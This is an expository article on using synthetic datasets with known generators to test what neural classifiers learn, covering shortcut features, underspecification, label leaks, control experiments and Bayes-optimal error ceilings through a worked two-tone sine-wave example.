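# Synthetic datasets with known structure as tests of what neural classifiers learn

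## Why accuracy alone does not show what a classifier has learned

A neural network can score well on a task by using a property that its designers never meant it to use. To check for this, researchers train networks on synthetic datasets, whose examples come from a program called a generator. The generator draws a class, some values that vary within the class and some random noise, and turns them into a labelled input. Its author therefore knows exactly what separates the classes, and researchers can compare what a network learned with what they put into the data.

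A classifier takes an input, such as an image or a row of measurements, and returns one of a fixed set of labels. A neural classifier does this in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a fixed nonlinear function. The last layer produces one score per label, and the classifier returns the label with the highest score. Training usually starts from random weights. The training algorithm runs examples with known labels through the network, computes a loss (a number that grows as the scores get further from the correct labels) and changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats these steps many thousands of times.

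Training rewards a low loss, regardless of whether the classifier predicts labels for the right reasons. Practitioners then measure accuracy on held-out examples, which come from the same source as the training examples but were not used in training. This test catches a network that has merely memorised its training examples, but not one that has learned a rule that works for the wrong reason, as long as the rule works throughout the source.

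*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example. Its training images showed stars in the top right or bottom left corner and moons in the top left or bottom right. A plain three-layer network easily classified new images of the same kind, but its accuracy fell to chance when the objects appeared elsewhere, because it had learned to classify them by location. At least three rules fit the training images: classifying by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by location. Testing on more held-out images from the same source would not distinguish these rules, because all three give the same answers on those images.

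### The basic terms

The intended feature is the property of the input that defines the class and that the designer wants the network to use, such as shape for stars and moons. A shortcut feature, such as location in that example, predicts the label in the training data but does not define the class. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a paper on medical imaging, describes networks that detect a collapsed lung by the chest drain used to treat it. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) call the intended feature the "core" feature. They found that networks can prefer a shortcut that is easier to extract than the core feature, even when it predicts the label less well.

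A latent variable is a quantity that the generator sets but the network never receives directly, such as the coordinates of a star. A nuisance factor is a latent variable that changes the input but should not change the label. Noise is random variation that carries no information about the class. The same variable can have different roles in different datasets. Location was a shortcut only because it correlated with the class. If stars and moons had both appeared everywhere in the image, location would have been a harmless nuisance factor.

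These definitions unavoidably depend on what the designer wants. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution depends on who is judging, and *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports that the field still has no unified formal definition of a shortcut feature. Anyone who writes a generator must at least specify which variable sets the label.

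### Equal scores, different rules

The ambiguity in the stars and moons example also occurs in large networks. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of a standard image network on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that sets arbitrary choices in training such as the starting weights. All of them scored about 75.9% on held-out photographs, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation grew to 2.4 points. A copy's score on ordinary photographs hardly predicted its score on the pixelated ones.

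That experiment shows that the networks learned different rules, but it does not identify them. A language task from the same paper involves a known feature, the association between professions and gender. The networks scored how similar two sentences are, and all of them agreed with human ratings about equally well (correlations of 0.87 to 0.90). Yet they differed widely in how strongly they associated professions with gender. The correlation between a network's gender associations and the actual share of women in each job ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

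D'Amour and colleagues use the term underspecification for cases in which many solutions fit the data and score equally well on accuracy, so arbitrary details of training determine which one a network learns. They distinguish this from cases in which a shortcut raises accuracy. For instance, doctors had drawn surgical ink around skin lesions that they judged cancerous, and any network that aims for the best accuracy on such images has to use the ink. A shortcut that raises accuracy will tend to reappear each time someone retrains the network. Under underspecification, however, one network may be sound while another trained the same way is not, so testing a single network provides little evidence about the training procedure.

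The data may also support predictive rules other than the one a network learns. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, trained several networks under a constraint that forced them to compute different functions, and these networks learned predictive features that ordinary training misses.

### What natural data leave open

An investigator who suspects that a classifier is using a shortcut in photographs or medical scans has to guess what the shortcut is, and sometimes the guess is good. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on chest X-rays from two hospital systems. They scored it by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it; guessing gives 0.5. The network reached 0.931 on new X-rays from the two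 systems together but only 0.815 at a third. Pneumonia labels were far more common in one system (34.2% of images) than in the other (1.2%), so ranking patients by hospital system alone gave 0.861. When tested on each system separately, the same network scored only 0.805 and 0.733. Much of the pooled score must have come from distinguishing the two systems, which a network could do from the image in more than 99.9% of cases.

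The researchers resampled the data so that the training sets differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. A tenfold difference was enough to raise the score on pooled data without any gain at the third site. But they wrote that they could not fully assess what else contributed to the hospital-specific biases. Nobody has a list of everything in an X-ray that predicts the label. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* notes that networks have often found predictors no one suspected, and cites networks that predict smoking status from photographs of the retina and racial identity from chest X-rays.

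By masking the relevant part of an image, researchers can test for a shortcut without having to name it. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) trained networks on full chest X-rays. For all five conditions they studied, the networks did better on images with the lungs masked out than on images that showed only the lungs. This is strong evidence that something outside the lungs predicts the labels, but weaker evidence of a shortcut, because an enlarged heart, one of the five conditions, lies outside the lung masks, and some fluid around the lungs may too.

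Researchers can also disagree about whether networks rely on a feature they all know about. An influential 2018 experiment blended the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, found that image networks mostly classified the blends by texture, and concluded that they rely on it. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that the blended images spread texture over the whole background and include colour and bits of outline along with it. They degraded one cue at a time instead. A standard network kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed the images to remove texture, and 28% when they cut the images into a grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape. This does not quite settle the question either, because the two drops are hard to compare. By their own measurements, a near-identical smoothing filter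 left about half of the texture in place, while the shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape. Texture, shape and colour occur together in photographs, and any tool that removes one also damages the others.

### Two tones in noise

A generator removes the bundling. Take one that produces 100 samples of a sine wave in noise:

x_n = a sin(2πfn/100 + φ) + ε_n,  for n = 0, 1, …, 99.

The class is the frequency f, which is either 5 or 12 cycles per window. The phase φ (where in its cycle the wave starts) and the amplitude a (its height) are nuisance factors. The noise terms ε_n are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance one. The network receives the 100 numbers x_n and, during training, the label, but never f, φ or a directly.

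If the generator draws φ uniformly over a full cycle and draws a the same way for both classes, any single sample of the signal has the same distribution whether f is 5 or 12. The classes differ only in how the samples relate to one another. The obvious way to tell them apart is to compare the signal's power at 5 and 12 cycles and pick the frequency with more power.

Other rules work too. Suppose every training wave has amplitude 4. A faster wave changes more from one sample to the next, and the average squared step between neighbouring samples is about 2 + 2a² sin²(πf/100), where the first 2 comes from the noise. This is 2.8 for the slow wave and 6.3 for the fast one, so a rule that classifies a wave as 12-cycle whenever the average squared step exceeds 4.5 makes hardly any mistakes. The rule that compares power is just as hard to fault on held-out waves of amplitude 4, so distinguishing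 the two rules requires waves of other amplitudes. A 5-cycle wave of amplitude 10 has an average squared step of 6.9, so the step rule misclassifies it as 12-cycle, and a 12-cycle wave of amplitude 2 has an average of 3.1, so the rule misclassifies it as 5-cycle. The power comparison gets both right. Step size is a shortcut feature in this dataset, and we can expose it by changing a while keeping f fixed, but nobody can make such a controlled change to a hospital.

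### Four meanings of "learned the intended feature"

Knowing the generator does not by itself settle what it would mean for a network to have learned frequency. The phrase could stand for any of these:

- The network reaches the best accuracy that any rule could reach on data from this generator.
- Its answer changes when f moves from 5 to 12 and stays the same when φ or a changes.
- Its answer depends on the right part of the input. Here the wave fills the whole window, so the right part is the signal's content at 5 and 12 cycles; in a generator that confines the wave to a short stretch, it is that stretch.
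- The frequency is readable inside the network, in the sense that a probe, a simple model trained on the network's internal activations, can recover f from them.

A network can meet one of these standards but not another, so each needs its own test. The step rule has nearly perfect accuracy at amplitude 4 but responds incorrectly when the amplitude changes. Conversely, a network that compares power at the two frequencies using only the first 50 samples responds correctly to f, φ and a, but it ignores half of the signal and so makes more mistakes than necessary when the wave is faint.

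A classifier can also use the right part of the input but rely on the wrong feature within it. Sourget and colleagues also trained networks to detect glaucoma, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from the optic disc. These networks did well when shown only the disc and performed close to chance without it. The size of the disc is not by itself a sign of glaucoma, but when the researchers slightly enlarged the visible disc region in images of one class only, the AUC of the networks trained on discs alone rose to 1.0.

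Readability is the easiest of the four to over-interpret. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, describe several ways to alter a network without changing its outputs. One is to add hidden units with arbitrary incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero. In a deep network, a group of such units could compute f perfectly, and a probe would find f there even though it had no effect on the answer. Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, observed something similar in practice. They generated images in 18 classes, each a combination of a layout, a shape and an edge style. Their networks labelled about 98% of carefully matched test images correctly, and probes could read off the three ingredients, mostly even in combinations absent from the probes' training data. Removing one ingredient, such as layout, from the internal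 activations should have reduced accuracy on that ingredient to chance, but accuracy stayed far above chance in all five networks. They caution that their removal method may be at fault, because it strips out only one linear trace of the ingredient.

Correct behaviour is weak evidence of what happens inside a network. Braun and colleagues took a network that classified handwritten digits and adjusted its weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 training images, plotted together, formed a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted label of any training image. They had to engineer this deliberately; ordinary training had produced activations that followed the digit classes. But ordinary training does leave smaller differences between networks. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, Mutlu (2026) trained pairs of networks from identical starting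 weights on the same digits in different orders, then gave both networks the same further training. In 16 of 20 pairs, the accuracies came within 0.2 percentage points, but the internal activations remained measurably different and the two networks still disagreed on about 3% of images.

In the extreme case, a network's behaviour carries no information about its mechanism. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) constructs two small networks, one with feedback loops and one without, whose outputs have exactly the same probabilities for every input at the moment of response. No number of input-output trials can distinguish them, but recording from a single interior unit does so at odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

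## How a synthetic signal dataset is built and checked

All the tests described so far assume that the generator does what its author thinks it does. If a coding error makes one class slightly louder than the other, a network can classify by loudness, and a researcher who believes the classes differ only in frequency will wrongly conclude that the network learned frequency. After writing the signal model, the author therefore has to check for unintended differences between the classes.

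### Building the two-tone dataset

The first step is to define the class rule. In the two-tone example, class 0 has a frequency of 5 cycles per window and class 1 has 12. Whole numbers are convenient because a sine wave that completes a whole number of cycles has the same energy (the sum of its squared samples) whatever its phase. For amplitude a, that energy is 50a² over 100 samples. At 5.3 cycles the energy would vary with phase by up to ±1.5a², and at 12.3 cycles by up to ±0.7a², so the classes would differ slightly in the spread of their energies.

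The generator then draws the nuisance factors, phase and amplitude, without using the label, so knowing them doesn't help predict the class.

The author then sets the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise. A sine wave of amplitude a has an average power of a²/2, and the noise here has a power of 1, so a ratio of r requires an amplitude of √(2r). An amplitude of 1 gives a ratio of 0.5, and the amplitude of 4 in the earlier example gives a ratio of 8. Engineers usually express the ratio in decibels (dB), as ten times its base-10 logarithm, so these two ratios are about −3 dB and 9 dB.

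Some noise is useful because it hides patterns created by sampling. A noiseless 5-cycle wave sampled at 100 points usually takes only 20 different values, five times each, whereas a 12-cycle wave takes 25 values, four times each. A network could separate the classes perfectly by counting distinct values, without recognising frequency. Noise with a variance of one removes this difference.

In outline, the program looks like this:

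```
make_dataset(size, ratios, seed):
    start the random number generator from seed
    repeat size times:
        label = 0 or 1, with equal probability
        f     = 5 if label is 0, otherwise 12     # class rule
        phase = uniform between 0 and 2π          # nuisance factor
        r     = random choice from ratios         # signal-to-noise ratio
        a     = sqrt(2 * r)
        for n = 0 to 99:
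            x[n] = a * sin(2π*f*n/100 + phase) + normal(0, 1)
        save x and label
        save f, phase and a in a separate file

train        = make_dataset(20000, {0.25, 0.5, 1, 2}, seed 1)
test_same    = make_dataset(10000, {0.25, 0.5, 1, 2}, seed 2)
test_between = make_dataset(10000, {0.35, 0.7, 1.4}, seed 3)
test_louder  = make_dataset(10000, {8, 32}, seed 4)
```

The first test set differs from the training data only in its random seed, so it cannot detect a network that relies on step size within the training range of loudness. The other two use signal-to-noise ratios that never occur in training. At a ratio of 32, even 5-cycle waves typically have larger steps than any 12-cycle wave in training, so a rule based on step size would fail on them.

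Bauw, Velasco-Forero and Angulo (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks for Sampling-Invariant Embeddings of Organized Signal Sets*, split their data by signal length, sampling rate and signal-to-noise ratio. Each input is a set of five simulated radio signals in a fixed order, and its class is one of 19 templates, such as three chirps (tones whose frequency rises or falls steadily) followed by two stretches of pure noise. The generator draws a length and a sampling rate for each signal and a signal-to-noise ratio for each set, all independently of the template. The researchers removed the values reserved for validation and testing from the training grids, so no test signal shares any of these three values with a training signal. They also gave each dataset its own seed. However, the test values all lie inside the training range (signal-to-noise ratios of 9 to 28 dB, against 7 to 30 dB in training),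 so good results would be weak evidence of performance on much fainter or louder signals.

Their best network often confused the template of three chirps followed by two noises with its mirror image, two noises followed by three chirps. The likely cause is that the network joins the five signals in a chain, with every connection pointing towards the middle, and averages over the chain at the end, so a sequence and its reversal should produce similar outputs. A confusion between two categories of photographs would be harder to trace to a particular fault, because the categories differ in so many ways.

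### Generators before deep learning

Statisticians worked this way long before large neural networks existed. In their 1984 book *Classification and Regression Trees*, Breiman, Friedman, Olshen and Stone described a generator with three fixed base waves and three classes, each of which uses a different pair of the waves. Revow, in *Waveform dataset*, describes each input as a random mixture of its class's two waves, sampled at 21 points. With the noise included, the signal model is

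x_m = u h_i(m) + (1 − u) h_j(m) + ε_m, for m = 1, 2, …, 21,

where h_i and h_j are the two base waves, u is a random weight between 0 and 1, and ε_m is noise with mean zero and variance one. The pair of waves is the class and u is a nuisance factor. In a later version, Breiman, Friedman and colleagues (1988) added 19 columns of pure noise.

The generator's probabilities are known, so its users can work out the Bayes-optimal classifier, the rule with the lowest possible error. The documentation David Aha supplied with the code, *Waveform Database Generator* (1988), gives the best possible accuracy as 86%, compared with 72% for the book's decision trees and 78% for a method that copies the label of the most similar training example. *Bagging Predictors* (Breiman, 1994) repeats this figure as an error of 14.0%, but *Arcing Classifiers* (Breiman, 1998) gives 13.2%, from a simulation with 18,000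 points. The documentation mentions 5,000 test cases. If the 14% figure came from counting errors on those, its sampling error would be about half a percentage point, and the two figures would be compatible. It seems safest to give the lowest possible error as 13 to 14%.

*Arcing Classifiers* also explains that Breiman used artificial data because, with real data, nobody can compute the optimal rule or draw fresh training sets at will. Breiman added three generators in that paper, and the lowest possible error rate for one of them, "twonorm", is easy to calculate. Its two classes are spherical clouds of points in 20 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction and centres 4 units apart. The best boundary lies halfway between the centres, so the lowest possible error rate is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 2, which is 2.3%. Breiman's decision trees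 misclassified 22.1% of points because a tree cuts the space parallel to its axes and the best boundary runs diagonally.

Researchers can now generate a labelled dataset with one line of code. The function *sklearn.datasets.make_classification* in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, places normally distributed clusters at the corners of a hypercube and assigns each cluster to a class. The user chooses how far apart the corners are and how many columns are informative, redundant, duplicated or useless. According to scikit-learn's documentation, Isabelle Guyon designed the method for a 2003 benchmark in variable selection.

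Such a tool must still be used carefully. By default, it reassigns 1% of the labels at random. With two classes, half of those labels stay the same on average, so even a perfect rule gets about 0.5% wrong. If the user turns shuffling off, the informative columns always come first, so a method for finding important columns could look good only because it favours early ones.

### How a generator leaks the label

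A label leak is a shortcut feature built into a generator by accident. Unequal loudness is an easy one to create. Suppose the 5-cycle wave always has amplitude 0.5 and the 12-cycle wave 1.0, perhaps because they come from separate functions that nobody compared. The signal energies are then 12.5 and 50. The noise adds 100 on average, so the totals average 112.5 and 150.

These totals vary between inputs with a variance of 2 × (100 + 2 × signal energy), which gives standard deviations of 15.8 for the faint waves and 20.0 for the loud ones. A rule that picks the 12-cycle class whenever the total exceeds 131 is right for about 88% of the faint waves and 83% of the loud ones, or 85% overall. The rule does not use frequency, since shuffling the 100 samples within each input would leave its answers unchanged.

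A network could do better still without learning which frequency belongs to which class. It could measure the power at 5 and at 12 cycles and classify each signal by whether the larger value is high or low, ignoring which frequency it came from. This works about 96% of the time. The intended rule, which classifies by which frequency has more power, works about 99% of the time on the same data, so accuracy hardly separates a network that learned the intended rule from one that learned the author's mistake.

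The author has to equalise the signal-to-noise ratio before adding the noise, because rescaling the finished inputs is not enough. Dividing each input by the square root of its total energy makes the totals equal, but the faint waves still contain proportionally more noise than the loud ones and look rougher.

Leaks also come from how the program handles noise, padding and random seeds. If it draws one noise sequence per class and reuses it, a network can identify the class by recognising that sequence. If one class has shorter signals and the program pads them with zeros, the number of zeros reveals the label. If the training and test sets start from the same seed, the test set may repeat the training examples, which hides memorisation.

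### Controls

The direct way to fix a loudness leak is to give every class the same distribution of power. Equal averages are not enough. If one class always had amplitude 1 and the other alternated between 0.5 and 1.32, their average power would be the same, but a faint or loud wave would still reveal its class. The distribution should also be wide, because the step-size rule works well when every wave has the same amplitude.

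Researchers who generate artificial glitches, the short bursts of instrumental noise that disturb gravitational-wave detectors, have applied this control carefully. Dooney, de Boer and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Domain Synthesis of Gravitational-Wave Detector Glitches*, trained a neural network to produce glitches of seven types, and then asked whether a second network could tell them from real ones. "Real" and "generated" are the two classes in this test, so any careless difference in processing would leak the label. The researchers paired each of 3,151 held-out real glitches with a generated one of the same type and scaled both in the same way. For a second round they buried the glitches in simulated detector noise, drawing a fresh noise sequence for every example. Real and generated glitches of a given type took their signal-to-noise ratios from the same pool of observed values. (In this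 field the term means the square root of the signal's energy when the noise has unit variance, so a two-tone wave of amplitude 1 would score 7.1.)

Without noise, the second network was right 95.7% of the time, compared with 73.6% for a logistic regression, which only weights and adds up the raw samples. With noise, the figures fell to 66.0% and 58.9%. Because of the shared pool, loudness cannot explain how the classifiers still told the glitches apart, so the generated glitches must differ from the real ones in shape. The gap between the two classifiers suggests that much of the difference lies in combinations of samples that a weighted sum cannot capture.

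Classes can be matched on more than power. In *A Synthetic Dataset for Deep Learning*, Lan (2019) made each digit image by drawing 1,024 pixel values from a normal distribution, the same one for every digit, sorting them, and placing them in the background, edges and interior of a digit shape taken from a real handwritten one. Because the pixel values have the same distribution for every digit, a classifier can identify the digit only from how they are arranged.

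A more general check is to remove the intended feature, retrain the network and see whether accuracy falls to chance. In the two-tone program, this means changing one line so that the generator picks f at random from 5 and 12 instead of taking it from the label. If the generator is correct, the signals then contain nothing that predicts the label. On 10,000 test examples, chance accuracy has a standard deviation of half a percentage point, so a score of 52% points to a leak. The faulty version with unequal amplitudes could score as high as 96%. The check can miss shortcuts that depend on the intended feature, however. Step size depends on frequency, so removing the frequency difference also removes the step-size shortcut, and accuracy falls to chance even though the original data contain the shortcut.

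Training a simple classifier on the nuisance factors alone takes seconds and is a more sensitive test than training on noisy signals. The program above saves phase and amplitude in a separate file, and a small decision tree can try to predict the label from those two numbers alone. In the faulty dataset it would be right every time, because amplitude determines the class. This test covers only the variables that the author thought to save. A classifier that uses simple summaries of the finished signals, such as total energy, catches some of the problems this test misses.

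Simple summaries can also show that a task is easier than it looks. Bauw and colleagues compared their networks with two decision trees, one using 320 spectral measurements and the other 44 statistical ones, and found both unexpectedly hard to beat. With some other sets of templates, the simple measurements did better than every trained network. The classes could still be easy to tell apart even though the test was fair, with separate parameters for training and test signals.

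Dar, Sonkar and Sharma (2026), in *New Fractional Ambiguity Function Integrated with CNN-Based Machine Learning for Signal Classification*, tried to make simple cues useless by design. They wanted to compare three ways of turning a signal into a picture before a network classifies it. One was the ordinary spectrogram, which shows how much power a signal has at each time and frequency. Another was the ambiguity function, which compares a signal with copies of itself shifted in time and frequency, and the third was their own variant of it. Their signal model for class c is

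x_c[n] = (b[n] + s[n] + m_c[n]) e^{iψ_c[n]} + w[n], for n = 0, 1, …, 127.

Here b is a faint chirp and s is a faint steady tone, both sampled the same way for every class, and w is noise. The class determines m_c, a short pattern or motif, and ψ_c, a warp that bends the frequencies of the whole signal by a class-dependent amount. The eight classes form four pairs with nearly identical motifs. In one pair, one motif is a single tone and the other is two tones so close together that they almost merge. The spectrograms of a pair are hard to tell apart by eye, and Dar and colleagues intend the warp to be the main difference between classes.

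Over 50 trials, networks that used the new picture had the highest median accuracy and those that used spectrograms had the lowest, which fits the design. But the motif also helps identify the class, because it differs slightly within each pair and clearly between pairs, where one has a stack of harmonics and the other has two chirps. Since the signals differed in both motif and warp, we cannot tell how much of the advantage comes from the warp. Training once with the same motif in every class and once with the same warp would separate the two effects. The noise variance is only 10⁻⁸, while the faint chirp alone has a power of about 0.2, so regularities as slight as the repeated values in a noiseless sine wave could survive.

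Similar spectrograms are weak evidence that two signals are alike, because an ordinary spectrogram discards phase. Dooney and colleagues also trained a different type of generator, whose imitations of one glitch type had clearly unrealistic waveforms. Gravity Spy, a standard glitch classifier that uses spectrogram-like images, still assigned 87% of these imitations to the intended type, with an average confidence of 97%.

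The last control is to vary the random seeds for the data and for training. The data seed matters because even a sound generator can produce a leaky dataset if the dataset is small. Among 200 examples, amplitude and class will typically show a correlation of about 0.07 by chance, compared with about 0.007 among 20,000. D'Amour and colleagues showed with 50 image networks that the training seed can change which rule a network learns. Dar and colleagues changed both seeds together in each trial, so their ranking is unlikely to be due to chance, but their results don't show how much of the spread came from the data and how much from training. Holding one seed fixed while changing the other would separate the two effects.

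### Minimal and realistic generators

The controls are easiest to apply when the generator is simple, and some researchers argue for making it as simple as possible. In *Investigating Neural Architectures by Synthetic Dataset Design*, Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022) want each input to contain exactly the information the task requires. Using a simplified task of judging depth in images, they found that the U-Net, a popular design, is poor at connecting distant parts of an image, and they could then test which additions fixed this.

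However, a minimal generator tests only whether a network can learn a particular feature. If two classes differ only in frequency, a network that classifies them well can learn frequency. This doesn't show whether the network would still learn frequency if the classes also differed in a feature that was easier to learn, as classes in real data nearly always do.

For *Timesynth*, Haque, Elhabian and Pettine (2026) fitted formulas to real recordings of heart activity, brain activity and blood flow, then generated new signals with parameters drawn from the fits. The signals have plausible rhythms, and their amplitude, frequency and phase are known at every moment. The team used them to test forecasting rather than classification, and found that models with similar average errors could differ by as much as 53 degrees in phase error. Smooth oscillations cannot reproduce the tall spike of a heartbeat,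 so the researchers fitted their heart model only to the stretches between spikes. A classifier that relied on the spike would have nothing to use in such data. Realistic parameters can also bring back the leaks that an author worked to remove. If someone fitted the formulas separately to healthy and sick patients, and the sick patients had faster hearts, heart rate would predict the label in the synthetic data too.

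Dooney and colleagues' generator turns 100 random numbers and a glitch type into a waveform without needing a formula. None of the 100 numbers has an assigned meaning, so nobody can use the generator to change a glitch's frequency while holding everything else fixed. Without a formula, nobody can write down the best possible classifier for its output either.

Matching also makes the dataset less realistic. In real glitches, loudness and shape are correlated, and drawing the signal-to-noise ratio independently of shape removes that correlation within each type. Loudness even helps to define some types. Gravity Spy recognised 70 of 100 generated "Koi Fish" glitches when Dooney and colleagues set the signal-to-noise ratio to 187, the average for that type, and none when they set it to 20. Making all seven types equally loud would test more cleanly whether a network recognises shape, but no detector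 produces glitches in those proportions.

Resemblance to real data is a poor guide to how useful synthetic data are. In *Beyond Realism*, Simionescu and Costa (2026) replaced a growing share of their generated samples with copies of training examples. The samples mixed more closely with the real data, but adding them to the training set helped less. Synthetic data that are easy to recognize can still improve training. A network could pick out Dooney and colleagues' noiseless generated glitches 95.7% of the time. Yet when only 95 real examples were available, adding generated glitches to reach 5,000 per type raised accuracy in classifying the seven types from 85.7% to 91.0%.

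When researchers use synthetic data to find out what a network has learned, the most important realistic feature is the presence of the kinds of shortcut that the network would meet in practice. An author can add these shortcuts gradually, starting with a minimal generator that passes every control, then introducing one realistic factor at a time and rerunning the controls after each. If a control score rises above chance, the most recent addition is the first thing to check.

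## Comparing a network with the best possible classifier

No network can be more accurate on a generator's data than the Bayes-optimal classifier. Depending on that classifier's accuracy, a network that scores 97.8% may be doing as well as the data allow, or it may be missing most of the useful information.

### The Neyman–Pearson lemma

Suppose a classifier has to decide whether an input x belongs to class A or class B. The likelihood ratio is p(x|A)/p(x|B), where p(x|A) and p(x|B) are the probabilities of x under each class (or probability densities, for continuous inputs). In 1933 Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that the best classifier answers "A" whenever this ratio exceeds a fixed threshold, in the sense that no other rule can recognise a larger share of the A inputs without also mistaking a larger share of the B inputs for A.

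The proof compares inputs by how much detection they add per unit of false alarm. Answering "A" for a particular x adds p(x|A) to the rate of correct detections and p(x|B) to the rate of false alarms, so this amount is the likelihood ratio. The threshold rule answers "A" for the inputs with the highest ratios until the false alarm rate reaches α, the most we will accept. Any other rule with the same false alarm rate has to replace some of these inputs with ones below the threshold, which add less detection per unit of false alarm.

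Lowering the threshold on the likelihood ratio raises both the true positive and false positive rates, and plotting one against the other gives a ROC curve. No classifier's curve can rise above that of the likelihood ratio. If the two classes are equally common and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best threshold is 1, so the rule picks the class that makes the input more probable. This rule is the Bayes-optimal classifier, and its error rate is the Bayes error.

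The lemma applies regardless of which features the designer intended the classifier to use. The best rule uses everything in the input that helps distinguish the classes, including any shortcut feature that adds information to the intended one, and even measurements that carry no information about the class by themselves.

### The ceiling for two tones

We can calculate the best possible accuracy for the two-tone generator by hand. We use waves of amplitude 0.5, which have a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.125 (−9 dB) and are fainter than any in the training set described earlier. On that set, the best rule would make only two or three mistakes in 10,000, and any decent network would look perfect.

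Suppose first that the phase is fixed and known. Every 5-cycle input is then the same wave s₅ plus noise, and every 12-cycle input is the same wave s₁₂ plus noise. Because the noise is normal with variance one, the density of x under a class with wave s is proportional to exp(−½ Σ (x_n − s_n)²). Both waves have energy 50a² = 12.5, so most terms cancel in the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, leaving

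log [p(x|12 cycles) / p(x|5 cycles)] = Σ x_n s₁₂(n) − Σ x_n s₅(n).

The best rule multiplies the input by each wave, sample by sample, adds up the products and picks the wave with the larger total. When the input is a 12-cycle wave, the total for that wave averages 12.5 and the total for the other averages zero, so the difference averages 12.5. The noise gives this difference a variance of 12.5 + 12.5 = 25, or a standard deviation of 5. The rule makes a mistake when the difference falls below zero, which is 2.5 standard deviations below its average. This happens with probability Q(2.5), or about 0.6%, where Q(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds z.

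The two classes are normal distributions with the same covariance, as in Breiman's twonorm data. *Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality* (Theisen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gives the lowest possible error in this case as Q(d/2), where d is the distance between the centres in standard deviations, here 5.

In the actual dataset the phase is random, so the density of x has to be averaged over all phases. The result is

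p(x|f) ∝ I₀(a R_f), with R_f = |Σ x_n e^(−2πifn/100)|.

The factors left out are the same for both frequencies, and the Bessel function I₀ increases with its argument, so the best possible rule for this generator picks the frequency with the larger R_f. Since R_f² is proportional to the input's power at frequency f, this rule is the power comparison described at the start. It doesn't involve a, so it remains the best rule when the amplitude varies, as long as amplitude has the same distribution in both classes.

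At the wrong frequency there is only noise, so the chance that R²/100 exceeds a value t is e^(−t). Averaging this chance over the values that R²/100 takes at the right frequency gives an error rate of ½ exp(−E/4), where E is the signal energy. With E = 12.5, this is ½ exp(−3.125), or about 2.2%.

Not knowing the phase therefore makes mistakes 3.5 times as common. If a researcher trained a network on random phases and judged it against the 0.6% figure, many mistakes that no classifier could avoid would appear avoidable.

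The theoretical limit also has to match the number of classes. In *Software Defined Demodulation of Multiple Frequency Shift Keying with Dense Neural Network*, Kozlenko and Vialkova (2025) trained a small network on 100,000 synthetic tones of random phase, each at one of 64 frequencies. They report that it came within 2 dB of the limit at a bit error rate of 1%, but they calculated the limit with the formula for two tones. With 64 tones, each tone carries six bits and the best receiver needs roughly 5 dB less energy per bit to reach that error rate, so the network was further from the limit than the comparison suggests.

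### What a gap reveals

A network that does worse than the best possible classifier is failing to use some information in its input, and the size of the gap can help to identify that information. On random-phase waves of amplitude 0.5, a rule that compares power using only the first 50 samples gets about 10% wrong, and a rule based on step size gets about 47% wrong even with the best threshold. A network with an error of 2.3% can't be relying on either. At amplitude 4 all three rules are nearly perfect, so the comparison is most informative when the signal is faint enough for the rules to have different error rates.

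A network may fall short of the best possible classifier because it saw too few examples, because its design cannot express the best rule, or because training ended at a poor solution. The gap in error alone does not show which cause is responsible. Theisen and colleagues separate the difficulty of a distribution from the difficulty caused by a lack of samples, and point out that a network trained on a limited dataset may have little chance of reaching the lowest possible error. With a generator, a researcher can produce more training data and see whether the gap closes.

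Measuring a small gap between the network and the best rule requires a large test set. At an error rate of 2.2%, the error rate measured on 10,000 examples has a standard deviation of about 0.15 percentage points. It helps to run the best rule on the same examples and count those that only the network gets wrong, since both will fail on many of the noisiest inputs.

Networks get close to the known best possible accuracy on simple signals. *Rethinking* (2022) compares a neural network for decoding radio signals with the maximum-likelihood decoder, which picks the most probable symbol. Their error rates were similar, especially when there were few symbols to choose from.

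Even when a network is as accurate as the best possible classifier, its accuracy does not show which computation it uses. A network could find the power at each frequency by multiplying the input by a sine and a cosine, summing each product, and adding the squares of the two sums. It could also store each wave at 16 evenly spaced phases and use the best match. The nearest stored phase is at most 1/32 of a cycle from the true one, so the best match gives at least 98% of the score an exact match would give, and the two networks would make almost the same decisions.

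The ceiling also applies only to inputs that the generator produces. Two networks with an error of 2.2% could give different answers to an 8-cycle wave, and the comparison would not show this.

### Ceilings from learned generators

Nobody can write down the probability of a photograph under the class "cat", so Theisen and colleagues used images from a generator they had trained. The generator was a normalizing flow, an invertible network that turns points drawn from normal distributions, one per class, into images. An invertible transformation loses no information, so the lowest possible error on the images equals the lowest possible error on those points, which they could calculate. They describe the result as the "exact Bayes error of an approximate distribution".

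The researchers then generated synthetic versions of two standard datasets, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing, and made the task harder by widening the clouds. Image networks came close to the lowest possible error on the easier versions and fell further behind on the harder ones. This comparison is sound because the networks were trained and tested on images generated by the flow.

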